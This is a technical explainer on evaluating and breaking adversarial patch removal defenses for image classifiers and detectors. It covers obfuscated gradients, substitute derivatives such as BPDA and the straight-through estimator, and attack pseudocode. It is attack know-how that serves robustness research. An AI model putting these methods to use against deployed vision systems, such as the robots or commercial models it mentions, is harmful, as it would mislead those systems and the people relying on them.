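# Attacking patch removal defenses through non-differentiable masks and inpainting

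## What does a patch removal defense do, and where does the gradient stop?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. In the physical world, it can be a printed sticker. A patch removal defense looks for the patch, cuts it out, fills the hole, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier (which names what a picture shows) or object detector (which also draws a box around each thing it finds). Researchers judge such a defense mostly by attacking it. The usual attack follows a gradient, but cutting out pixels with a yes-or-no mask destroys the gradient, so the attack can fail even if the defense is weak.

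### The attacker

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). A standard classifier classified their photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Most earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) changed every pixel, but only a little. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the allowed changes as those that move no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. A common ε is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 brightness levels out of 256, which people rarely notice. Such attacks still work, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used them to make GPT-5.4,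 Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models misperceive images. But the attacker has to control the image file. Outside the computer, such faint noise loses its effect when the camera angle or the lighting changes (*Local Gradients Smoothing*, 2018).

A patch attacker gets few pixels and no limit on what to do with them. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, and kept it off the main object. They optimized such patches on one set of photographs, then pasted them into the corner of 100 others. With ordinary pixel values, the network's top answer became the attacker's chosen class in 74.1% of attempts. In symbols, the attacked image is

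$$x_{adv} = (1-R)\odot x_{clean} + R\odot p$$

where $p$ holds the patch's pixels, $R$ is a map with 1 inside the patch region and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

The attacker here is also "white-box": they know the downstream model's architecture and weights, and every detail of the defense, including its threshold. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make one exception for defenses that draw random numbers at test time, where the attacker knows the distribution but not the values drawn. Real attackers often know less, but a defense that holds against this one should hold against weaker ones. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same threat model to robots. The attacker places a single patch, with any content they choose, in a robot's field of view to steer it toward a chosen action. The paper also considers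 a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and observe the robot's predicted actions.

### One image through the pipeline

A patch removal defense finds the patch, such as one stuck to a wall in a street photograph, and then masks or inpaints it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) call this approach "one prevailing paradigm" of defense in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*.

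The defense first runs a localizer, which gives every pixel a score for belonging to a patch. The localizer may be a trained network or a fixed rule. *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a small segmentation network. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed rule that measures how much information each window of the image shares with its neighbors, and how each area reacts to a second round of JPEG compression. Both measurements tend to reveal a patch because it comes from a different source than the photograph around it.

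Next, a threshold turns the scores into a hard mask $M$. SAC sets the threshold at 0.5, so it keeps a pixel that scores 0.49 and removes one that scores 0.51, exactly as it would if the score were 0.99.

The raw mask is often ragged, so many pipelines repair it. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the mask by a few pixels, an operation called dilation, because its localizer sometimes missed pixels at the patch's border. SAC goes further with "shape completion". If the defender expects square patches, SAC finds every square of the expected sizes that differs from the mask in few enough pixels, and removes them all. This provably covers the entire patch when the raw mask is close enough to the true one.

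Finally the pipeline fills the hole and merges:

$$\hat{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot c$$

Here $x$ is the incoming image, including the patch. The mask $M$ is 1 at each pixel to remove and 0 at each pixel to keep. The fill $c$ supplies the replacement values, and $\hat{x}$ is the cleaned image that goes to the downstream model. For a pixel of value 0.8 and a black fill ($c=0$), the output is 0 if $M=1$ and 0.8 if $M=0$.

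SAC and PAD fill the removed patch with black, and PatchZero fills it with the dataset's average pixel value. Jedi, as described in *SpaNN* (2025), reconstructs the region by inpainting, and *Jujutsu* (2021) uses a generative network to fill it with plausible content. It isn't clear that reconstruction works much better than simple filling. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 11 defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and found simple erasure, such as black filling, generally effective.

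Papers use opposite conventions for the mask. In PatchZero's equations, 0 marks the patch and 1 marks the pixels to keep, which swaps the two factors but leaves the operation the same. From here on, $M=1$ always means "remove".

If the localizer always finds the exact region, then $M=R$ whatever the patch looks like, and substituting $x_{adv}$ into the pipeline equation gives $(1-R)\odot x_{clean} + R\odot c$. The patch content $p$ no longer appears, so the attacker can only hide what was behind the patch. Xu and colleagues tested this ideal case on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, by supplying the true mask. Accuracy under attack was 81.42%, compared with 81.60% on clean images and 14.35% for the undefended classifier. Cutting and filling therefore work well when the mask is right, so the attacker has to target the localizer.

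### Gradient attacks on a patch

To find a harmful $p$, the attacker needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of $L$ gives, for each patch pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack that Mądry and colleagues describe for whole images, takes a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the allowed set back inside it, and repeats. (It climbs the loss; the "descent" is on the negative of $L$.) For a patch with free pixel values the update is

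$$p^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(p^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{p} L(h(x_{adv}^{t}),y)\right)\right)$$

where $h$ is the downstream model, $y$ the correct answer, $\alpha$ the step size, $t$ the step number and $x_{adv}^{t}$ the image carrying the current patch $p^t$. The clip keeps each value between 0 and 1.

With the step size $\alpha = 0.01$ that Liu and colleagues use, a patch pixel at 0.50 moves to 0.51 if its gradient is +0.0003 and to 0.49 if its gradient is −2. Both changes are the same size because the sign function discards the gradient's magnitude. A pixel at 0.995 with a positive gradient would reach 1.005, but the clip returns it to 1. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not change.

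Liu and colleagues run 200 such steps, enough to take a pixel from black to full brightness and back. An attacker who perturbs the whole image under a limit of ε = 0.031 would reach that limit on the fourth step.

### Where the derivative disappears

Now put the defense in front of the model, so that the loss depends on $h(\hat{x})$. The attacker needs to know how each pixel $i$ of the cleaned image responds to each pixel $j$ of the incoming one. Differentiating the pipeline equation, for one color channel, gives

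$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = (1-M_i)\,\delta_{ij} + (c_i - x_i)\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j} + M_i\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_j}$$

with $\delta_{ij}=1$ when $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel and 0 otherwise.

The term with $(1-M_i)$ is the direct path, which carries gradient only through pixels that aren't masked. The term with $\partial M_i/\partial x_j$ describes how changing the image changes the mask. It would be the most useful to an attacker, because it would show how to stop the localizer from masking the patch. But the mask comes from a threshold, so this derivative is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it is undefined. The last term covers the fill, and it is also zero for black or mean-color fill because $c$ doesn't depend on the image.

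If the mask covers the whole patch, then, every term vanishes for every patch pixel. Projected gradient descent takes 200 steps and goes nowhere.

Not every stage is to blame:

| Stage | Behavior of the derivative |
|---|---|
| Localizer, trained network | Differentiable |
| Localizer, fixed rule | Varies; JPEG compression, which PAD uses, rounds numbers, and rounding is a step function |
| Threshold | Step function: zero on both sides of the cut |
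| Dilation | A maximum over neighboring pixels; usable in itself, but the threshold before it blocks the path |
| Shape completion | Step function: compares a pixel count with a tolerance |
| Black or mean-color fill | Constant, so it has nothing to pass on |
| Inpainting | Depends on the algorithm |
| Fill sampled from a generative model | Random: changes from run to run |
| Merging by the pipeline equation | Differentiable in $x$, $M$ and $c$ |
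| Downstream model | Differentiable |

Some pipelines contain several of these obstacles. Jedi thresholds a map of local entropy (roughly, how disordered the pixels are), passes the result through a neural network, thresholds again, and then inpaints.

### Non-adaptive and adaptive attacks

A non-adaptive attack avoids the defense's non-differentiable steps by ignoring the defense. It computes the patch against the downstream model alone and then submits it to the full pipeline. Xu and colleagues call this a "downstream-only" attack. Its gradient is correct for the downstream model but not for the defended pipeline. The attack tests whether the localizer recognizes patches that nobody tried to disguise.

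Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. For example, Liu and colleagues attack the entire SAC pipeline by replacing the threshold's derivative with a substitute.

"Adaptive" describes what the attacker knows and aims at, but it doesn't guarantee that the search works. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense can write out the whole pipeline, compute its gradient, and get zeros, in which case the attack hasn't tested the defense.

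### Obfuscated gradients and the 2018 case studies

Athalye and colleagues call this failure obfuscated gradients. The defense's design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, so a vulnerable model looks robust. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation, such as the hard mask, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, such as a randomly sampled fill, so the gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, typically where a defense runs a network many times and feeds each output back in as the next input. The derivative becomes extremely small or large as it passes back through these steps. This can happen when a model generates the fill over many successive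 steps.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model in the defense's own paper. These defenses dealt with small changes to the whole image, so the figures don't transfer to patches, but several of their components also appear in patch removal defenses.

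Thermometer encoding is the defense most similar to the hard mask. It replaces each color value with a row of yes-or-no comparisons, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by using a smooth substitute for the comparisons when computing the gradient. A version that added adversarial training (training the model on attacked images) fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding.

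Another defense dropped random pixels and restored them from the rest of the image, much like removing a patch and inpainting it. The strongest variants in that paper had kept over 60% accuracy, which the paper attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Averaging gradients over many draws and using a substitute derivative reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0%. A third defense randomly resized and padded the image. The paper proposing it had dismissed an attack over more of the possible draws as computationally impossible, but such an attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

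PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable version. The PixelDefend paper considered an attack through the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. An attack nevertheless reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, built on a similar idea, was only partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time.

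Athalye and colleagues (2018) could not refute the modest claims of the two defenses without obfuscated gradients, both of which used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the other defense kept 15% at half that ε. Overclaiming has continued since. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), variants of known, simple attacks still regularly break defenses from top conferences.

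## Does a zero gradient through the mask mean that the defense is robust?

No, a zero gradient only means that tiny changes to the current patch don't change the loss. A robust defense has to withstand every patch the attacker could choose, including ones that look nothing like the current patch. A hard mask makes it easy to confuse a zero gradient with robustness, because cutting out a patch both neutralizes it and makes the gradient zero.

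### Deriving the derivative

Take a single pixel $i$ of the cleaned image, $\hat{x}_i = (1-M_i)x_i + M_i c_i$, and ask what happens to it when the incoming pixel $x_j$ changes a little. The value $x_i$ changes only if $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel. The mask value $M_i$ can change even if they aren't, because the localizer usually computes each score from a whole neighborhood. The fill $c_i$ changes if the pipeline computes it from the image. Applying the product rule to $(1-M_i)x_i$ gives $(1-M_i)\delta_{ij} - x_i\,\partial M_i/\partial x_j$, and applying it to $M_i c_i$ gives $c_i\,\partial M_i/\partial x_j + M_i\,\partial c_i/\partial x_j$. Adding these up gives the formula from the previous section:

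$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = (1-M_i)\,\delta_{ij} + (c_i - x_i)\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j} + M_i\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term passes a surviving pixel's change through unchanged, and the last accounts for changes in the replacement values. In the middle term, the factor $(c_i-x_i)$ is the amount by which pixel $i$ would change if the pipeline removed it. With a black fill, this factor is −0.8 for a pixel of brightness 0.8 and 0 for a pixel that is already black.

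The rest of the middle term splits further. If $s_i$ is the localizer's score, $\tau$ the threshold and $H$ the step function that jumps from 0 to 1, then $M_i = H(s_i-\tau)$ and

$$\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j} = H'(s_i-\tau)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j}$$

When the localizer is a trained network, $\partial s_i/\partial x_j$ is usually usable, and the zero comes from $H'$, the slope of the step. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the same obstacle inside neural networks. The derivative of a unit with a yes-or-no output is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold (as the limit of ever steeper slopes), so gradients never flow through the unit. This is why neural network researchers replaced hard-threshold neurons with smooth ones in the 1980s.

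An attack will almost never land exactly on the threshold, and the software would probably return zero there too. PyTorch is a widely used library that computes derivatives automatically, and its documentation page *Autograd mechanics* lists rules for points where no derivative exists. If the function is neither convex nor concave at such a point, PyTorch fills in a value by continuity. A step has slope 0 on both sides, so this rule gives 0. The attacker therefore gets an array of zeros and no error message.

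### Patch missed, partly covered or fully covered

With a hard mask and a constant fill, only the first term is left, and the gradient of the loss at patch pixel $j$ shrinks to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = (1-M_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_j}$$

If the localizer misses the patch, so that $M_j=0$ at each of its pixels, the attacker gets the downstream model's full gradient there, as if there were no defense. Such misses occur. When Liu and colleagues limited how strongly a patch could alter the pixels beneath it, SAC's protection weakened as the patches became imperceptible, though it still did much better than no defense. But this gradient contains no information about the localizer, so the next step may push the patch over the threshold, and the loss then collapses. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives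 a similar example from simulated physics, where a ball has to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. Following the gradient toward more momentum makes the ball miss the bar.

When the mask covers only part of a patch, only the uncovered pixels have a gradient. If PatchZero's localizer misses a rim one pixel wide around a 100 by 100 patch, 396 of the 10,000 pixels stay uncovered. Projected gradient descent updates those 396 and leaves the other 9,604 frozen. That gradient is correct, but it doesn't capture how changing the rim also shifts the localizer's scores for the pixels inside it, and some change might uncover the interior. Only the middle term could show this. Such a change is plausible, since Liu and colleagues report that attacks, especially adaptive ones, can disturb their segmenter so that it misses parts of a patch.

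When the mask covers the whole patch, every patch pixel has a gradient of zero, and zero is the right answer. Suppose the localizer is continuous and no score sits exactly at the threshold. Then a small enough change to the patch leaves every score on the same side of the threshold. The mask stays the same and so does the fill, and the downstream model receives an identical image. The loss is therefore exactly constant around the current patch. (An inpainted fill can have a derivative of its own, which complicates this.)

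This zero gradient exists and is correct, so it doesn't quite match what Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient, which is "nonexistent or incorrect". *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as the local gradient being a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie. That definition fits better, because a zero gradient has no direction.

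A patch may still do harm even when the mask covers it completely. Its content can affect scores outside the patch, so a larger change to that content might make the pipeline black out a real object next to the patch.

### A pipeline with one pixel

Even if small changes to this patch have no effect, a different patch can still get past the localizer and cause harm. A pipeline with a single pixel is enough to show this.

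Let the attacker choose the pixel's brightness $p$, from 0 to 1. The localizer's score is $s(p)=\sigma(10(p-0.5))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Brighter pixels therefore look more like a patch. The pipeline removes the pixel if the score is 0.5 or higher and fills the hole with black. The attacker's loss is $2\hat{x}$, twice the brightness that reaches the downstream model. Altogether:

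$$L(p) = \begin{cases} 2p & p < 0.5 \\ 0 & p \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

| Brightness $p$ | Score | Pixel | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | kept | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.27 | kept | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.48 | kept | 0.98 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | removed | 0 | undefined |
| 0.51 | 0.52 | removed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | removed | 0 | 0 |

The loss is flat at zero from 0.5 upward. Just below 0.5 it jumps to almost 1, then falls steadily toward lower values. The attacker's best patches are just below 0.5, where the loss is highest.

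At $p=0.8$ the direct path contributes nothing, because $1-M=0$. In the middle term, $c-p$ is −0.8. The localizer's slope $ds/dp$ is about 0.45, so darkening the pixel would lower its score. The attacker needs this information, but the term is zero because it is multiplied by $H'=0$. Substitute derivatives replace that zero with a positive number. Any positive value would make the gradient negative and move $p$ down toward the edge.

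Suppose we run projected gradient descent for 200 steps with the same step size as before, 0.01. A pixel that starts at 0.8 stays at 0.8. A pixel that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.49 after 29 steps, with a loss of 0.98. The thirtieth step takes it to 0.50, the pipeline removes it, and it stays on the plateau for the remaining 170 steps. An evaluator who keeps the best patch of the run would report a loss of 0.98, while one who keeps the last patch would report 0.

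A non-adaptive attack does no better. It ignores the localizer and maximizes $2p$, so it drives the pixel to full brightness, where the localizer's score is 0.99 and the patch is easiest to detect.

The gradient at 0.8 is zero whether or not this defense is robust. If the downstream model gives a wrong answer whenever the loss exceeds 0.9, every brightness between 0.45 and 0.5 is a successful attack. If the loss must exceed 1.5 instead, the attacker needs a brightness above 0.75, and the defense is perfectly robust because the pipeline removes all such pixels.

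A zero gradient can even make the weaker of two defenses look stronger. Drop the threshold and use the score itself as the mask, so that a suspicious pixel fades instead of vanishing: $\hat{x}=(1-s(p))\,p$. The loss is now smooth. At 0.8 its slope is about −0.63, and the attack walks down to a brightness of about 0.39, where the loss peaks at 0.59. An evaluator who starts both attacks at 0.8 would measure a loss of 0.59 for the soft mask and 0 for the hard one, and would prefer the hard mask. The true worst cases are 0.59 and almost 1. (In a real pipeline a soft mask may well be worse, since a faded patch can still do damage.)

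Random guessing is a poor way to get off the plateau. A random guess between 0 and 1 has a one in 20 chance of landing between 0.45 and 0.5. If ten pixels each had to land in such a gap independently, the chance would be about one in ten trillion, and a 100 by 100 color patch has 30,000 values. Real localizers don't score pixels independently, so this isn't an estimate for any actual defense, but it suggests that random search can easily miss a gap that exists.

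### Zeros that look trustworthy

Repeating the measurement may not expose the problem, as Suh and colleagues show by adding random noise to the input of a step function. Every sample has a slope of exactly zero, so the average slope and the measured variance are both zero, which makes the estimate look perfectly reliable. Yet the function's average output changes smoothly as the input moves, so the true slope of that average isn't zero.

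In the one-pixel pipeline, the averaged gradient can have the wrong sign. With $p$ at 0.6 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of the draws fall below 0.5 and survive, each with a slope of +2. The average slope is then about +0.32, so an attacker following it would brighten the pixel. But the true slope of the average loss is about −2.1, because a darker pixel would survive more often. The averaged gradient misses this because the individual gradients, though correct, don't include the jump in the loss at 0.5.

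Making the threshold technically differentiable doesn't necessarily help either. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) examines a sigmoid so steep that it behaves like a jump. Nearly all of its gradients are tiny and a rare few are enormous. A small batch of samples usually misses the rare ones, so the measured variance is low although the error is large. Suppose the one-pixel pipeline used $M=\sigma((s-0.5)/0.01)$ as its mask. At $p=0.8$, $M$ differs from 1 by about $2\times10^{-20}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $M$ to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero again.

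This kind of rounding produces zero gradients in real classifiers, even undefended ones. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On a small convolutional network, all 500 of the filled-in bubbles tested had a gradient of exactly zero at the first attack step. The same was true of all 500 filled-in bubbles and all 500 empty ones on ResNet-20, a larger network. The models were so confident that 32-bit arithmetic stored their output as exactly 1 and 0. A modified loss function avoided the problem. These zeros were numerical errors, unlike the zero for a fully covered patch, but neither kind is evidence of robustness.

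### Does a harmful patch exist, and can the attack find it?

Two questions need separate answers. Is there a patch that both escapes the mask and fools the downstream model? And if there is, would this particular attack find it? Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turn the difference between them into a quantity. Their true adversarial risk is the average loss when each input gets the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Evaluators can't usually compute that, so they report the loss that some specific attack $f$ achieves. The gap is the defense's "obscurity" to that attack:

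$$\text{Obscurity}(f) = L_{\text{true}} - L_{\text{measured}}(f)$$

No permitted attack can do more damage than the worst case, so the gap is never negative, and a weak attack always makes the defense look more robust than it is. For the one-pixel pipeline attacked from 0.8, the true value is almost 1 and the measured value is 0, so the obscurity is almost 1.

It is easy to hide a model's gradient without making the model more robust. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a classifier that stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats, and the attacker just has fewer clues about where to find them.

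The comparison is somewhat unfair to patch removal, because hiding the percentages gives no protection, while a mask deletes pixels. In the one-pixel example, the mask cuts the worst possible loss from 2 to just under 1. So a zero gradient doesn't show that a defense is ineffective either, and the protection it gives has to be measured some other way.

Uesato and colleagues did this for a defense that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Attack images computed against the undefended classifier left the defended one with 15% accuracy on ImageNet. They then attacked the complete system without derivatives, by nudging all the pixels in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and comparing the resulting losses. Accuracy fell to 0%, which showed that the first attack had missed harmful inputs.

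Against an adversarially trained network like that of Mądry and colleagues, the same derivative-free attack left 51% accuracy, compared with 47% for gradient attacks. Only 0.2% of images fooled the network under the derivative-free attack but not under the gradient attack. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but it makes a large hidden weakness less likely.

Derivative-free attacks can get stuck on a plateau too. From $p=0.8$, an attack that compares the losses at 0.79 and 0.81 finds a loss of zero at both points. It has to test a point more than 0.3 away to find a difference.

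A successful attack settles both questions because the patch it found must exist, but a failed attack alone settles neither. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports working attacks on Local Gradients Smoothing and a watermark-based defense, two early methods that suppress suspicious regions. Their accuracy dropped from about 70% and 50% to around 10% once the attack took the preprocessing into account.

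## How do attackers replace the derivative of a threshold?

Attackers keep the real threshold when they run the pipeline, but compute the gradient as if the threshold were a smooth function. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Its success depends on which smooth function the attacker picks, and for a hard mask, the most convenient choice gives a gradient that moves the patch in the wrong direction.

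### BPDA step by step

Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass sends the image through every stage and ends with the loss. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies the derivatives of the stages together, last stage first, so one stage with a zero derivative wipes out everything that passes through it. To get past such a stage $g$, the attacker

1. picks a differentiable function $\tilde{g}$ with $\tilde{g}(x)\approx g(x)$,
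2. runs the forward pass with the real $g$, so that the loss is the defended pipeline's true loss,
3. runs the backward pass with the derivative of $\tilde{g}$ in place of the derivative of $g$,
4. moves the patch one step along the resulting gradient and returns to step 2.

The method relies on the condition in step 1. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients still lead to adversarial examples as long as the two functions are similar. The attack often needs more iterations because no step is exactly right.

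Using $\tilde{g}$ in the forward pass too turns the pipeline into an ordinary differentiable model, but the attacker then optimizes against a different pipeline from the one the defense runs. When Athalye and colleagues tried this, it failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

BPDA replaces the threshold's derivative but does not remove the jump in the loss. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) treats the derivative and the jump as separate problems, which it calls "gradient mismatch" and "forward discontinuity". To get around the jump, it attacks smooth stand-in models and then tests the resulting images on the real model. It also runs an attack that uses no gradients.

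In code, the swap takes one line:

```
best_loss = -infinity
repeat 200 times:
    x     = paste(photo, patch)
    s     = localizer(x)
    hard  = 1 where s >= 0.5, else 0
    soft  = substitute(s)
    M     = soft + constant(hard - soft)    # the swap
    x_hat = (1 - M) * x + M * fill
    loss  = L(model(x_hat), label)
    if loss > best_loss: save patch and loss as the best
    patch = clip(patch + 0.01 * sign(d loss / d patch), 0, 1)
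```

Here `constant` makes the software treat a value as fixed during the backward pass. In the forward pass, the two copies of `soft` cancel, so `M` equals the hard mask. The bracketed term has zero derivative during the backward pass, so `M` has the derivative of `soft`.

Attack libraries offer this ready-made. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a wrapper that takes a defense and a substitute function. Its example wraps the entire defense and uses the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as the substitute.

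### The straight-through estimator

The idea predates adversarial patches, because researchers who trained neural networks with yes-or-no units had the same problem of a zero derivative. Bengio and colleagues credit a 2012 online lecture by Geoffrey Hinton with a solution, which they called the straight-through estimator (STE). It goes backward through the threshold "as if it had been the identity function". The identity function has slope 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

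Their test network worked somewhat like a removal pipeline. It had 2,000 yes-or-no gates, each multiplied by another unit's output to either pass it on or switch it off. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, the straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven variants they compared. A version trained with an estimator they had proved unbiased, meaning correct on average, had an error of 1.89%.

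The straight-through estimator is biased. Bengio and colleagues say that its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of binary units, but that this isn't guaranteed through more layers. The estimator is therefore better suited to a pipeline with one threshold than to one with several in sequence.

The STE is BPDA with $\tilde{g}(s)=s$, but the name is ambiguous. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), researchers use it both for this crude replacement and for an estimator derived from a probability model. Athalye and colleagues and Ding and colleagues also use it for an attack that treats a whole preprocessing defense as the identity. From here on, STE means treating only the threshold as the identity. The distinction matters because treating only the threshold as the identity and treating the whole defense that way can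 push a patch in opposite directions.

### Three substitutes on one pixel

In the one-pixel pipeline, the localizer gives a pixel at $p=0.8$ a score of 0.95, and the pipeline removes it. The pixel does harm only if its brightness is below 0.5, so a useful gradient at $p=0.8$ has to be negative.

The attacker can treat **the whole removal module as the identity**, $\hat{x}=x$, when computing the gradient. The localizer and the mask then drop out, leaving the slope of the downstream loss, +2. The attack brightens the pixel until it reaches 1, as a non-adaptive attack does, so an evaluator could run this, call it an adaptive BPDA attack, and learn nothing about the localizer.

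**Identity for the threshold only (STE).** The localizer stays in the gradient. With $w$ for the slope that replaces the threshold's zero,

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = 2\,(c-p)\,w\,\frac{ds}{dp} = 2\times(-0.8)\times w\times 0.45 \approx -0.72\,w$$

The STE sets $w=1$, which gives −0.72. The pixel gets darker, as it should.

The attacker replaces the threshold with a sigmoid centered on it, $\tilde{g}(s)=\sigma(k(s-0.5))$, where $k$ is the steepness. Its slope is $w=k\,\sigma(k(s-0.5))\,(1-\sigma(k(s-0.5)))$. For $k=10$ and a score of 0.95, the slope is about 0.11, so the gradient is about −0.08, which has the right direction but is much weaker.

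Published evaluations have used all three replacements. Liu and colleagues used whole-module identity against rival defenses such as JPEG compression, and the STE against their own defense, SAC. Xu and colleagues used a sigmoid against PatchZero. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) also used a sigmoid, against SAC and their own face recognition defense, RADAP.

The table shows what happens over 200 steps of 0.01 from $p=0.8$. "Last loss" is the loss after the final step.

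| Substitute | Gradient at 0.8 | Where the pixel ends up | Best loss | Last loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, whole module | +2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity, threshold only | −0.72 | alternates between 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Sigmoid, $k=1$ | −0.17 | alternates between 0.49 and 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, $k=10$ | −0.08 | alternates between 0.41 and 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Sigmoid, $k=100$ | 0 after rounding | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

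With the STE and the two gentler sigmoids ($k=1$ and $k=10$), the pixel reaches 0.49 on step 31, where the loss is 0.98. The substitute derivative still affects the gradient after the pixel has escaped the mask, so the later steps differ. The STE and the sigmoid with $k=10$ produce gradients that treat the mask as if it faded in gradually, so the pixel keeps moving away from the threshold even though it could stay just short of it without being masked. With $k=1$, this effect is too weak to keep the pixel from crossing the threshold again, and it then moves in and out of the mask. In all three cases the pixel moves away from its best value, so the pseudocode saves the best patch.

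### Why a weak gradient is enough

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of −0.08 and −0.72 both move the pixel by 0.01. If the attacker multiplied the gradient by the step size instead, the first move, with a gradient of −0.08, would be only 0.0008, and 200 steps might not reach the edge.

However, the sign of zero is zero, and at $k=100$ rounding makes the gradient at $p=0.8$ exactly zero, as it did for the very steep mask in the previous section.

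The STE can fail the same way. A trained localizer usually produces its scores with its own sigmoid, which the STE doesn't replace. If that sigmoid's input is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic stores the score as exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero before it reaches the patch. The version that worked best for Bengio and colleagues avoids this because it passes the gradient directly to the sigmoid's input. In the one-pixel example, that would give a gradient of −16 instead of −0.72.

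Taking the sign also doesn't make relative sizes irrelevant. In a real image, one patch pixel influences the scores of many pixels around it. For a fully covered patch and a constant fill, its gradient is a sum over all of them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}_i}\,(c_i-x_i)\,w(s_i)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The attack sums the weighted contributions of all pixels before taking the sign. The STE gives every pixel a weight of $w=1$, while a sigmoid with $k=10$ gives a pixel that scores 0.55 about 22 times the weight of one that scores 0.95. The two substitutes can therefore produce different signs for a patch even if they produce the same sign for a single pixel.

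### Filters and masks

Whole-module identity isn't a foolish choice in general. Athalye and colleagues introduced it for preprocessing steps that satisfy $g(x)\approx x$, such as denoising, where the output looks much like the input. The derivative of $g$ is then roughly 1, and the attacker can take the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and apply it directly to the original:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=x_0} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x_0)}$$

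Here $f$ is the classifier and $x_0$ the current image.

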